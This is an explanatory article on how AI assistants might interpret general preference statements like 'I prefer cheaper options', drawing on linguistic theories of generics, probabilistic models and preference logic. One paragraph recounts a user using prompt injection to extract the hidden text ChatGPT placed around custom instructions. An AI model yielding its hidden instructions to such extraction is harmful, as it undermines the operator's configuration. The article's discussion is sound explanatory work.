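# How AI Assistants Should Interpret General Preference Statements and Their Exceptions

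## What a general preference statement leaves unsaid

People often tell AI assistants their tastes in short general sentences such as "I prefer cheaper options", "I like window seats" or "I hate long answers". Each is a general preference statement, an unquantified statement of what a person prefers that the speaker means to apply beyond the present request. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can store these statements and use them weeks later in conversations about other topics. The assistant then has to decide matters the user never mentioned. Linguists and philosophers have studied sentences with similar gaps since the 1970s, mostly using examples about ducks and mosquitoes, and their work is a good starting point.

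A user might write "I prefer cheaper options" while looking for a hotel, then months later ask the same assistant for a printer cable, a car seat for her child and a flight to a funeral. If two cables fit the printer and one costs half as much, she presumably wants the cheaper one. The car seat is harder, because she may not have been thinking of such purchases when she stated the preference. The flight is harder still, because the cheapest one might land an hour after the service begins.

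Her sentence leaves three questions open. The first is how strong her preference is, since she doesn't say whether she would sit through a six-hour layover to save $30, or $300. The second is how widely it applies, since "options" could cover everything she ever buys, only travel, or only what she buys for herself with her own money. This range can be measured by prevalence, the share of relevant choices in which a person would want the assistant to follow a preference, and her words fit 95% about as well as 60%. The third is what should happen when a lower price conflicts with something else that matters in the situation, such as arriving on time.

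The answers to these questions can vary independently. One person may apply a weak preference for low prices to every purchase, choosing the cheaper option only when two are equally good. Another may haggle hard over household goods but never think about price when buying for her children. An assistant that confuses how strong a preference is with how widely it applies will book the first person miserable flights to save money and buy the second a cheap car seat she did not want.

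A conflict also doesn't show that the user has changed her mind. The woman flying to the funeral still prefers cheaper options. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, separates a preference's validity from its applicability, which is whether a preference the user still holds should guide the answer to the present request. Current models often miss this distinction and over-apply stored preferences, using them in situations that call for setting them aside. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules".

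### Generics, habituals and their exceptions

A generic is a sentence that states a generalization without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". "Ducks lay eggs" and "ravens are black" are both generics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test that shows the quantity is missing. If someone asks how many ravens are black, a person can answer "all ravens are black" or "most ravens are black", but not "ravens are black".

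A habitual is a generic about one individual's repeated behaviour. In his entry for the Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics (2006), the linguist Greg Carlson contrasts "Mary ate oatmeal for breakfast this morning" with "Mary eats oatmeal for breakfast". The first is true or false depending on a single breakfast, while the second depends on a regularity that no particular breakfast can settle. Some linguists reserve the word "generic" for sentences about kinds, but many analyse these and habituals in the same way. The psychologists Tessler and Goodman (2019) give both a single formal account in *The Language of Generalization*.

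"I prefer cheaper options" resembles a habitual sentence about the speaker. It describes one person over an open-ended series of occasions, without "always" or "usually", and it also applies to occasions that have never arisen. Carlson illustrates this last feature with a very small town whose residents all chew sugarless gum, each unaware that the others do. Although this could be a coincidence, anyone who accepts the sentence "residents of this town chew sugarless gum" accepts that something explains the pattern, such as the local dentist's advice or the stock of the only shop, and would expect a newcomer to take up sugarless gum too. Similarly, the user's remark about hotels is some evidence about what she wants in a car seat, although she has never bought one, but the comparison doesn't settle how strong that evidence is.

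Three well-known features of generics make that hard to judge. The most familiar is that they tolerate exceptions, which are cases where a generalization does not hold although it remains true. "Birds fly" is true despite penguins and ostriches. Carlson's example for habituals is Elena, who eats oatmeal for breakfast but need not eat it at every breakfast. Nobody has found a satisfactory number of mornings she can miss before the sentence becomes false, and there may be no such number, because the frequency that a habitual requires depends on the activity. Tessler and Goodman point out that "Mary climbs mountains" could describe a few climbs a year, while "John runs" would be odd to say of a man who ran three times last year. Preferences plausibly behave the same way. An observer learns almost nothing from three cheap grocery trips in a year, but three cheap flights may be every flight the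 person took.

The second feature is insensitivity to prevalence, the share of cases in which the generalization holds. People accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs, so the first sentence cannot be true of more ducks than the second. High prevalence also does not guarantee that a generic is true. More than 80% of books are paperbacks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false. Adding "usually" makes it true. So a listener who knows only that a generic is true cannot infer a percentage from it, and an assistant that knows only that its user sincerely prefers cheaper options has much the same difficulty inferring how often that preference holds.

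People may also accept a generalization based on few cases when the property is striking, meaning dangerous or otherwise alarming. Nearly everyone judges "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" to be true, although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has proposed that people accept such sentences on so few cases because they would do well to avoid the property. A traveller who says "I avoid night buses" after a single frightening trip may be generalizing in a similar way, though this is an analogy and not an experimental result.

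People accept a generic statement even when it holds in few cases, but when they hear one, they infer that it holds in most. An assistant that interprets language as people do would therefore take "I prefer cheaper options" as a stronger claim than the user had grounds to make.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long treated such sentences as defaults. As Carlson describes this approach, a system assumes that a habitual holds in any relevant instance unless it has specific information to the contrary. This is sensible, and it suits preferences too. But applying it still requires deciding which purchases are relevant, which is the question of range, and what information should override the default, which is the question of conflict.

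### Where preferences part from habits

The comparison with habituals has limits, and one appears to be grammatical. Many languages mark habitual sentences with a special verb form. In Ewe, a West African language, a suffix on "eat" gives the sentence the habitual meaning "she eats rice". Carlson notes that such markers go with verbs for events and processes and generally not with verbs for states. "Prefer" describes a state, and much of the generality in "I prefer cheaper options" seems to come instead from the bare plural "options". The speaker is reporting an attitude, which her behaviour may not reveal.

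An assistant that infers attitudes from behaviour can badly misjudge what a person likes. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (January 2026), which announced a feature that draws on a user's emails and photos, describes a person with hundreds of pictures taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that this person loves golf, when in fact the person loves a son who plays it. "Goes to the golf course" is a true habitual statement about this person even though "likes golf" is false. Conversely, someone who prefers cheap hotels may stay only in expensive ones because an employer books them.

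Preferences are also comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines them as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". It cautions that whether somebody prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. She is evaluating the result she can get from the goods, so her ranking may change with her purpose. "Cheaper options" names only one side of a comparison and no purpose. A preference can also be expressed without the word "prefer". Hausman (2012) observes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that a waiter who asks "Which would you like?" is asking for a preference. An assistant will therefore meet general preference statements in many wordings.

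A user who turns down the cheapest flight probably doesn't have to take back what she said. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) discuss Millie, who says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. They argue that people tend to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so Millie would tend to drink the spoiled milk if any milk at all would satisfy hers. Because she doesn't drink it, they conclude that she desires only certain kinds of milk, even though "I want to drink milk" was true.

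Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie was not speaking loosely when she said she wanted milk. If told that what she really wants is fresh milk, she has nothing to withdraw, since she wants milk and she wants fresh milk. By contrast, a woman who lives just outside the city limits and tells people at a party that she lives in Paris has to concede, if challenged, that strictly she does not. Not every philosopher accepts this argument. David Braun distinguishes what people literally say from what they assert by saying it, which leaves room for the view that Millie asserted something true by saying something literally false. The dispute hardly matters for an assistant, because giving Millie the spoiled milk is a mistake on either account. Her case concerns a single glass, but a general preference statement leaves out the same kind of detail and applies to hundreds of choices, and the missing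 detail may be different in each.

Finally, people usually tell an assistant their preferences because they want something done. Condoravdi and Lauer (2009) show in *Performing A Wish* that a plain report of a desire can do more than inform when the circumstances are right. A mother who tells her child "I want you to clean your room before playing" has given an order, and a doctor who tells a patient "I want you to take these pills for a week" has given advice. On their analysis, "want" means the same in both. The mother's sentence is an order because the matter is still unsettled, the child is able to clean the room, and both understand that the child is obliged to do what she wants. Similar conditions hold between a user and an assistant, so "I prefer cheaper options" ordinarily works as a standing request.

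Unlike a command, a preference statement can conflict with an earlier one without replacing it. Condoravdi and Lauer note that a later command replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. A parent who says "Stay inside all day!" and later "Okay, go outside and play!" has revised the first order. But John can say that he wants to live alone and also wants to move in with Mary without contradicting himself. Likewise, if the user in the example adds in June that she prefers direct flights, she has not cancelled what she said in spring about price. The assistant now has two preferences to weigh, and she has not said how much each one matters to her.

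### Rules, constraints and one-off instructions

"Never book a layover" is a quantified rule. "Never" specifies how often the rule applies, at least for flights, while a general preference statement leaves this open. A single layover breaks the rule. But people use quantifiers more loosely than logic allows. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, adults tended to accept "all ducks lay eggs" while knowing that male ducks do not. A user who wrote "never" and then needs to reach a town with no direct flights would presumably rather hear about the problem than receive an empty list of results. Unlike a preference, though, the rule still bars the assistant from booking a layover without asking.

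Unlike a preference, an allergy is a hard constraint. A user who says "I'm allergic to peanuts" is stating a fact about her body, and no discount would justify ignoring it. That leaves little doubt about the strength of the constraint, but its range still has to be worked out. The allergy limits what she eats, and has no obvious bearing on a jar of peanut butter she is sending to her brother.

By contrast, a one-off instruction such as "Find me the cheapest flight on Friday" may bind the assistant completely, but only for that search. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises users to put stable preferences such as tone and format into permanent settings and the specific task into the prompt, and to avoid saving one-off details. People do not always make clear which kind of request they are making. Someone who types "something cheap, please" during a hotel search may mean that she always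 prefers cheap hotels or only that she wants one that weekend. An assistant that saves the remark as a lasting preference has created a generalization that the user never made.

### How a preference gets into the model's input

A language model bases its reply on the text in its input and what it learned in training, so a user's preference usually has to be in the input to affect the reply. The simplest way to put it there is for the user to state it in the conversation. The model then still has the statement and the text around it when the user asks the next question.

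Users can also state general preferences on a settings page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text field that applies to all of a user's chats and holds up to 1,500 characters for free accounts and 5,000 for most paid ones. OpenAI says it uses these instructions to teach its models to adapt "without overdoing it". Claude has a similar account-wide field, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguishes it from project instructions, which apply only to chats within one project. Users can therefore roughly limit where a preference applies by choosing where to enter it. For example, if someone enters "prefer cheaper options" in a project about furnishing a flat, the instruction won't apply to a chat outside that project about planning a funeral.

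Memory is the third route and the least visible to the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, an older version of the feature keeps an explicit list of saved items, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary drawn from past chats and other sources. ChatGPT looks for relevant material when it is likely to improve a response. Claude also keeps a running summary, and Syracuse University tells its staff and students that they can add to it directly, for instance by asking Claude to remember that they prefer concise responses. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) explains that a user's emails and photos often exceed by orders of magnitude the million tokens (word fragments) that Google's Gemini 3 can take in at once. The system therefore selects and condenses a few pieces for each request, a technique he calls "context packing".

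Selecting and condensing what a user said can remove the context an assistant needs to judge how widely a preference applies. The user wrote her sentence about price during a hotel search, on a particular budget. Months later, the model may receive only a line in a list, such as "prefers cheaper options", with no mention of the hotel. Lu and colleagues reproduce this arrangement in their benchmark, where each model receives the relevant preference among fifteen other remembered items, followed by the situation, some unrelated turns of conversation and the request.

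Developers can add wording that tells the model how to treat such a list. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in July 2023, a user got ChatGPT to reveal the text that surrounded them, which the programmer Simon Willison published in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. The text told the model that because it would see the user's profile in every conversation, the profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests". It also told the model to silently grade how closely each request related to the profile before answering. This wording gave a very low estimate of how often a profile would matter, and the estimate was the same for every user and every statement, whether about a taste for cheap hotels or a peanut allergy.

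Such wording can also rank instructions by their source. In workplace accounts, Anthropic has Claude favour the organization's instructions over the individual's, so a company's "Always respond in formal English" overrides an employee's "use a casual tone". Anthropic warns that behaviour may vary in rare cases of direct contradiction, because the ranking itself depends on instructions in the prompt. This kind of ranking applies only when there are two instructions to compare. The user who asks for a flight to a funeral has given only one, about price, and the reason to depart from it is the purpose of the trip.

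## Theories of how much a generic sentence claims

To judge whether a funeral is an exception to "I prefer cheaper options", an assistant needs some idea of how much that sentence claims. Linguists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of generics about animals, such as "Ducks lay eggs". Each can be applied to a preference by replacing the ducks with the user's choices and laying eggs with wanting the cheaper option. The accounts disagree about whether a generic claims anything about how many cases fit it.

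### Majorities and comparisons

The simplest theory is that a generic is true when more than half of the cases fit it. The linguist Ariel Cohen keeps this rule for some generics but not others. On what he calls the absolute reading, "tigers are striped" is true because a randomly chosen tiger is more likely than not to have stripes. On the relative reading, "Dutchmen are good sailors" is true because a Dutchman is more likely to be a good sailor than someone from a comparable country, although few Dutchmen are good sailors. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (2024) summarizes Cohen's theory as one in which the threshold depends on context and is either one half or the property's prevalence among the alternatives.

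Suppose a user says "I prefer cheaper options" and would take a cheaper, lower-rated hotel in three choices out of ten, while most travellers would do so in one out of ten. Her statement is false on the absolute reading but true on the relative one. An assistant that assumed she meant most of her choices would book her the lower-rated hotel far too often. In speech, intonation can show which reading is meant. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, explain that on Cohen's theory stress on the property brings out the absolute reading, while stress on the subject brings out the relative one. Someone whose friends all want the spa hotel may say "*I* prefer cheaper options", but the stress is usually lost when she types the sentence.

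Cohen adds the condition that a generic must hold in every salient part of a kind, but people do not seem to follow this rule. He uses it to explain why "bees are sterile" sounds false even though most bees are sterile, since queens are not. If a user's purchases divide naturally into things for herself and things for her child, the rule would make "I prefer cheaper options" true only if it held for both, and an assistant could safely apply it to a child's car seat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone found in 2010 that adults readily accept a generic whose property occurs in only one salient part of a kind. People also accept "birds fly", although penguins are a salient part of the kind and do not fly. A user who was thinking only of her own purchases may therefore have stated her preference sincerely.

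The relative reading is also too lenient. *Generics and typicality* (Van Rooij, 2018) recounts an objection based on the sentence "dogs have three legs". Owners look after injured dogs, so a dog is more likely than a wolf or a fox to be alive with three legs, which makes the sentence true on the relative reading. Likewise, someone who picks a cheaper, worse hotel twice in a hundred choices, when others do so once, does not prefer cheaper hotels in any sense that should guide a booking.

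### What holds when things are normal

Other theorists appeal to normality instead of proportions. Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Jeff Pelletier hold that "dogs have four legs" is true when every dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for that dog. The sentence stays true even if a dog loses a leg in an accident, because the accident was not normal. The account also supports the default reasoning that Carlson described, since someone who knows only that Fido is a dog can assume that Fido has four legs. Bernhard Nickel has developed a related view.

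This fits the flight to the funeral. Traveling to join a grieving family by a fixed time is not a normal trip for most people, so it counts as an exception. Her statement could still be true even after a bad year in which she never took the cheapest flight.

Van Rooij repeats an old complaint that the theory predicts little without an independent account of what is normal. In the car seat example, the parent may buy only one or two seats in her life, but buying one is an ordinary part of having a small child. The theory does not settle whether that purchase counts as normal when interpreting her remark about price.

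The theory also has difficulty when two generics are true together. "Ducks lay eggs" and "ducks have colourful feathers" are both true, but the normal duck would have to be female for the first sentence and male for the second. The same problem arises for a user who prefers cheaper options and also prefers direct flights. Whenever the direct flight costs more, no normal booking can satisfy both preferences. Defenders of the theory can restrict each generic to a suitable subkind, such as female ducks, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this threatens to make "ducks are female" true. An assistant that reasoned this way could make any preference statement true by restricting it to the choices where it holds.

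Rachel Sterken argues that both the force and the range of a generic vary with the conversation. When parents teach a child that "cats are black", they seem to claim that all cats are. A pupil who says it when asked what colours cats come in claims only that some are. Similarly, a user who says "I prefer cheaper options" may be claiming more in reply to "How should I choose your hotels from now on?" than in reply to "What sort of things do you look at?"

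Sterken's critics reply that her theory makes generics too flexible, since "tigers don't have stripes" is false whatever the speaker intends. Almotahari suggests in *Generic Cognition* that some of the apparent variation comes from sentences that are not generics. When the owner of a petting zoo tells visitors that "bears are tame", he means all the bears in his zoo. Similarly, a user who types "I prefer cheaper options" under a list of eight hotels may mean only the cheaper hotels on that list, and not be stating a general preference.

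### Generics as the mind's default

Sarah-Jane Leslie doubts that any proportion could explain which generics people accept. In *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations*, she argues that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalizing, and that quantifiers such as "all" and "most" are instructions to do something more demanding. She observes that no known language has a dedicated word for the generic the way English has "all" for universal statements. She explains this by saying that nobody needs an instruction to do what they would do anyway. Toddlers begin producing generics at about 30 months, as soon as they have enough syntax.

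On this view the content of a property matters as well as its frequency. Almotahari sets out Leslie's conditions as follows. A generic is true only if its exceptions are "negative", meaning that they merely lack the property. In addition, how many cases have to fit depends on the property:

- If the property is characteristic of the kind, as laying eggs is for birds, some cases are enough. For artifacts and social kinds, the property has to be the kind's function or purpose.
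- If the property is striking, some cases have to show it and the rest have to be disposed to.
- Otherwise almost all cases have to fit.

"Books are paperbacks" fails as a generic because its exceptions are "positive", meaning that a book that isn't a paperback has a rival property, a hard cover.

These conditions concern kinds, so applying them to one person's choices takes some guesswork. A user's deliberate upgrade to a better hotel is a positive exception, while paying more because only one room was left is a negative one. Applied strictly, the theory would make "I prefer cheaper options" false after one deliberate upgrade, which is hard to believe. The distinction is still useful because an assistant can learn something about the limits of the preference from the upgrade, but almost nothing from the user taking the last room.

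The Oxford philosopher Tom Ralston argues that Leslie's theory is better understood as describing the heuristics people use to judge generics than as a theory of what generics mean. It would still be relevant here, since a user presumably applies the same heuristics when she describes herself. Tessler and Goodman cite a finding by Leslie and Gelman that adults who hear "most spiders shed their skin" often remember it as "spiders shed their skin", but don't typically make the opposite error. Similarly, a user who once thought "I usually prefer this" may remember it as "I prefer this" by the time she writes to an assistant. If so, she may have no precise number in mind for how often the preference holds.

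### Distinctiveness and impact

Van Rooij and his colleague Katrin Schulz accept much of Leslie's psychology but think that statistics can express it. They start from how animals learn. In 1968 Robert Rescorla showed that rats come to associate a tone with a shock if shocks are more frequent after the tone than otherwise. This can happen even if only 12% of tones precede a shock. The rats respond to the difference between the two frequencies, which psychologists call contingency. Kochari and colleagues propose that the acceptability of "Gs are f" depends on the same difference:

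P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

The first term is the prevalence of the feature f in the group G, and the second is its prevalence in the groups the listener compares with G. If the listener has no other groups in mind, the second term drops out and only the prevalence of f in G matters. Unlike Cohen's theory, this one has no cut-off, so generics can be acceptable to different degrees.

For a preference, the natural alternatives are other people. Nearly everyone takes the cheaper of two similar printer cables, so the difference between the user and other people is close to zero there, and cables are unlikely to be what prompted her to describe herself. People differ much more in how they choose hotels. Comparing her with other people therefore seems a plausible way to explain why she said it.

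The experimental support is mixed. Kochari and colleagues showed people pictures of invented animals from two Galápagos islands and asked them to rate, from 0 to 5, how assertable a generic about one island's animals was. 80% of that island's animals always had the feature. The average rating fell from 3.51 when none of the other island's animals had it to 2.88 when 80% of them did. The formula had predicted a larger drop, from 4.5 to 2.5. About half of the 79 participants gave nearly the same rating both times, apparently ignoring the other island. Some users may likewise not be comparing themselves with anyone when they describe their tastes.

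The order in which people learn about kinds seems to matter too. In *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, Rothermund and Deutsch (2025) ran experiments with invented sea creatures and stones and found that distinctive attributes made generics more acceptable only for the kind participants learned about second. They reason that the first kind gives people something to compare the second with. If self-descriptions form in the same way, a woman may call herself thrifty because she once lived with a spendthrift, and an assistant that compares her with the average shopper would be making the wrong comparison.

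Van Rooij and Schulz have also proposed a causal version, which addresses a problem any assistant faces in telling a user's tastes from her circumstances. She may have taken a cheap hotel because she likes to save money or because she had only $80 that weekend. The causal version compares G with its alternatives separately under each background condition that affects the feature, then averages the results. For the user, this means comparing her with other people on the same budget. If all of them would take the cheap hotel too, her choice is evidence about her budget but little evidence about her taste.

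Their impact-weighted version gives extra weight to features people find threatening, so a dangerous feature needs less statistical support. In an experiment with 329 participants, *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* found a small effect of this kind. Making a feature dangerous raised assertability about as much as increasing its prevalence by three or four percentage points. An assistant could ignore this effect for most preferences about price or format.

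Psychologists have tried another comparative measure, cue validity, which is the probability that something belongs to the kind given that it has the feature. Anything that carries Lyme disease is very probably a tick, which might explain why people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease". Leslie reports a study that casts doubt on this explanation, in which she and her colleagues compared generics about dangerous properties with generics like "books are paperbacks". The two groups had the same average cue validity, but people were much more likely to accept the generics about dangerous properties. Cue validity is even less useful for preferences. If a shopper chose the cheaper cable, the chance that the shopper was this particular user is practically zero, however thrifty she is.

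Distinctiveness does better, but an assistant can't decide what to book from it alone. Suppose one user takes the cheaper option in 95% of choices, compared with 75% for other people, and another takes it in 25%, compared with 5% for other people. Both have a score of 0.20, but the assistant should usually pick the cheaper option for the first user and usually avoid it for the second. It needs to estimate how often the user takes the cheaper option by combining what the user said with what it knows about people in general.

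### A threshold that listeners have to guess

Tessler and Goodman compare generics to the adjective "tall", which has no fixed meaning in centimetres but still gives a listener some information about a person's height. In their model, a generic is true if the prevalence p is greater than a threshold θ. The threshold is 0 for "some" and 0.5 for "most". A generic has no fixed threshold, so the listener has to consider every possible value of θ.

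The listener starts with a prior, P(p), which describes how common the property is likely to be before anyone speaks. For an unfamiliar animal, it reflects how common the property is among other animals. After hearing the generic, the listener keeps only those combinations of p and θ that would make it true:

L(p, θ | sentence) ∝ [p > θ] × P(θ) × P(p)

The bracket equals 1 when p exceeds θ and 0 when it does not. Tessler and Goodman assume that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A prevalence of 0.9 exceeds nine tenths of those thresholds, and a prevalence of 0.2 exceeds only a fifth of them. In general, a prevalence of p exceeds a share p of the thresholds, so adding up over all of them gives

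L(p | sentence) ∝ p × P(p).

A listener who hears a generic sentence therefore weights each possible prevalence in proportion to its size. This makes high prevalences more credible and low ones less credible, but rules out only a prevalence of zero.

Tessler and Goodman explain which generics people accept by modeling a speaker who knows the true prevalence, p, and can either say the sentence or stay silent. She tends to choose the option that would bring the listener closer to the truth. If all thresholds are equally likely, the odds that she speaks are (p/m)^λ, where m is the mean prevalence under the listener's prior and λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. She is therefore more likely to speak than to stay silent whenever p is greater than m. This is in effect Cohen's relative reading, which Tessler and Goodman apply to all generics.

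The formula handles several puzzling cases. It gives "Robins are female" even odds, because half of robins are female and so are half of nearly every other kind of animal, so a listener would learn nothing from the sentence. It gives "Sharks don't eat people" slightly lower odds, although the sentence is true of about 95% of sharks, because an even larger share of other animals don't eat people.

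Tessler and Goodman tested the model on thirty generics about familiar animals. They asked 100 people whether they agreed with each sentence and had 57 people estimate how common each property was in a range of species. The share of the variation in agreement that each model could explain (r²) was as follows:

| Model | r² |
|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | 0.51 |
| Prevalence and cue validity | 0.73 |
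| Fixed threshold | 0.93 |
| Uncertain threshold | 0.998 |

Prevalence alone explained only about 1% of the variation in the middle range of prevalence, between 16% and 64%. Adding cue validity accounted for "lions have manes" but gave "mosquitoes don't carry malaria" a score of 0.58, when only 7% of people accepted it. The fixed-threshold model's best-fitting threshold was 0.34, but that fit required treating a fifth of the answers as random. The model also gave "tigers eat people" and "peacocks have beautiful feathers" the same score of 0.90, although people accepted the first 69% of the time and the second 99%. The uncertain-threshold model distinguished the two sentences and had two fewer parameters.

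The fit of 0.998 is remarkable, but Tessler and Goodman estimated the model's parameters from the same answers they then used it to explain, so the figure does not show how well the model would predict answers to thirty new sentences. The experiment also tested people as speakers, by measuring which generics they accept. An assistant is a listener, so it needs the other half of the model, which describes what to believe after hearing a generic. The animal experiment tested that half only indirectly.

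### What the same words add for different purchases

The following example and its priors were invented for this reference. Let p be the share of choices in which the user would take a cheaper but lower-rated option. The prior describes how much p varies among shoppers in general.

If the assistant has no idea how shoppers behave, its prior is uniform, with a mean of 1/2. Multiplying by p makes the line slope upward and raises the mean to 2/3. The Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is convenient for better-informed priors. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and larger values of a and b express more confidence. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), so multiplying by p turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b).

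| Purchase | Prior belief about p | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel room | Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Printer cable | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Child's car seat | Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Long flight | Half of travellers never do it, half do it in 60% of choices | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The increase in the mean always equals the variance of the prior divided by its mean, so the assistant learns most from her statement where people differ a lot. It learns almost nothing about cables, because it already expected her to take the cheap one. It learns a great deal about long flights, because it can rule out the half of travellers who never accept a worse flight to save money and so would not say such a thing. For the car seat, the estimate nearly doubles, but the assistant's recommendation probably should not change, because it should still expect her to reject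 the cheaper, lower-rated seat more than four times in five.

Multiplying the prior by p is also what an assistant should do after seeing the user take the cheaper option once, in a randomly chosen case, so the model gives her general statement the same weight as one observed purchase. That seems too little for a sentence she wrote to guide future choices, and an assistant might reasonably assume she meant a higher threshold than chance would give. Still, this result is a useful warning against letting one remembered statement outweigh dozens of her actual decisions, provided she made those decisions herself.

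All four rows assume she was talking about all four kinds of purchase. If the assistant thought there was only an even chance that "options" included car seats, its estimate for the seat would rise from 0.10 to about 0.14 instead of 0.18. The model applies only once a listener knows what the sentence covers and whom to compare the speaker with. Tessler and Goodman chose the comparison groups in their experiments by intuition, which they describe as a limitation.

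### Connections that no frequency captures

Some psychologists object that no model based on prevalence captures what generics mean. Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham distinguish principled connections from merely statistical ones. It makes sense to say that dogs have four legs by virtue of being dogs, but it sounds wrong to say that barns are red by virtue of being barns, even though "barns are red" is acceptable. In other examples, the truth of a generic doesn't seem to depend on frequency at all. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false. And "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true if that is her job, even if no such mail has ever arrived.

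Tessler and Goodman reply that p is a prediction about the next case, not a record of past ones. People don't think the next justice is more likely than not to have an even number, because they don't think the number has anything to do with the appointment. They do expect Mary to handle the first letter from Antarctica. Experimental work on habituals gives the reply some support, since expected future frequency explained people's judgements far better than past frequency did (r² of 0.93 against 0.03).

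Preferences require this reading of p. The user has never bought a car seat, so there is no past frequency to consult, and p has to describe which seat she would want. But the reply answers only part of the objection. Tessler and Goodman accept that two generics with the same p may support different inferences. "Dogs have four legs" suggests that dogs are supposed to have four legs, while "barns are red" doesn't suggest that barns are supposed to be red.

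The same holds for people. One user prefers cheaper options because she thinks luxury is wasteful, and another because she is paying off a loan this year. An assistant might assign both the same p for hotels, but the second user may want something quite different once the loan is paid off. Even before then, the two might choose differently when buying a gift for a friend, because the first user's reason may well extend to gifts and the second user might be embarrassed to give a cheap one. An assistant that stores only an estimate of p, or only the bare sentence, cannot make these distinctions. It would do better to store the reason whenever the user gives one.

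### Which account suits preferences

The uncertain-threshold model is the best of these accounts for estimating how often a user would want a preference followed. It gives a graded answer, and it separates what the sentence means from what the listener knows about hotels, cables and car seats. It also accounts for distinctiveness, since people tend to describe how they differ from what others expect. Its main lesson, which doesn't depend on its exact numbers, is that an assistant should ask how much people vary in a given kind of choice before deciding how much it has learned from a stated preference.

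The model is much less useful for exceptions. An assistant that knew its user would take the cheaper flight in 60% of cases still would not know whether the funeral was among the other 40%. Theories of normality do address that question, because they treat a preference as holding unless something unusual about the situation interferes. They don't define what counts as unusual, so the assistant has to work that out from the situation. It seems sensible for an assistant to use prevalence to make ordinary choices and normality to look for reasons to depart from them.

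No account in this group measures how strong a preference is. The phrase "cheaper but lower-rated" in the example above doesn't specify how much cheaper or how much lower-rated. The user might give up half a star to save $40 on a hotel but refuse to give up two stars for the same money, so the value of p depends on which pairs of hotels the assistant counts. If it counted only pairs that were identical except for price, p would be close to 1 for almost everyone, and the assistant would learn almost nothing from her statement.

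## What "I prefer A to B" implies about whole options

A traveller who says "I prefer cheaper options" mentions only price, but each flight she could buy also has a departure time, a seat and perhaps a stopover. To act on her preference, an assistant has to turn a comparison of prices into a comparison of whole flights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the formal study of this step to books by the philosophers Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963). Computer scientists began studying it later because they wanted programs to act on what users told them. They now have several rules for comparing whole options, which give different results mainly when there are trade-offs, where an assistant most needs guidance.

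Suppose four flights differ only in price and in whether they stop on the way: cheap-direct, cheap-stop, expensive-direct and expensive-stop. Most people would put cheap-direct first and expensive-stop last. The difficult choice is between cheap-stop and expensive-direct, because one has the better price and the other has no stop.

### Four readings

Some preference statements compare features that a single option can have together. If the traveller says "I prefer cheap flights to direct ones", a cheap direct flight belongs on both sides of the comparison. Halldén and von Wright avoided this by comparing only options that have A and lack B with those that have B and lack A, a rule now known as von Wright's expansion. Her sentence then compares cheap flights that stop with expensive direct ones, and leaves out flights that are both cheap and direct or neither. *A Postulate-Based Analysis of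 Comparative Preference Statements* (Kaci, 2012) calls such sentences importance statements, since they rank one feature against another. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) reports that one critic thought the expansion was really a principle about choosing, not preferring. This is not a drawback for an assistant that has to choose which flight to book.

"Cheap over expensive" needs no expansion, because no flight is both. But it doesn't specify which cheap flights must be preferred to which expensive ones. Let x be any option with A but not B, and y any option with B but not A. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

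| Reading | In symbols | What "cheap over dear" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | ∀x ∀y: x ≻ y | Every cheap flight beats every dear flight |
| Ceteris paribus | ∀x ∀y: x ≻ y if x and y are alike in every other respect | A cheap flight beats a dear one that is otherwise the same |
| Optimistic | ∃x ∀y: x ≻ y | At least one cheap flight beats every dear flight |
| Pessimistic | ∃y ∀x: x ≻ y | At least one dear flight loses to every cheap flight |

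The optimistic reading amounts to comparing the best flight on each side, and the pessimistic reading to comparing the worst.

The ceteris paribus reading, from the Latin for "other things being equal", compares only options alike in every other respect. Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, introduces it with a remark he made to his wife while they were choosing a table: "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table was better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would do.

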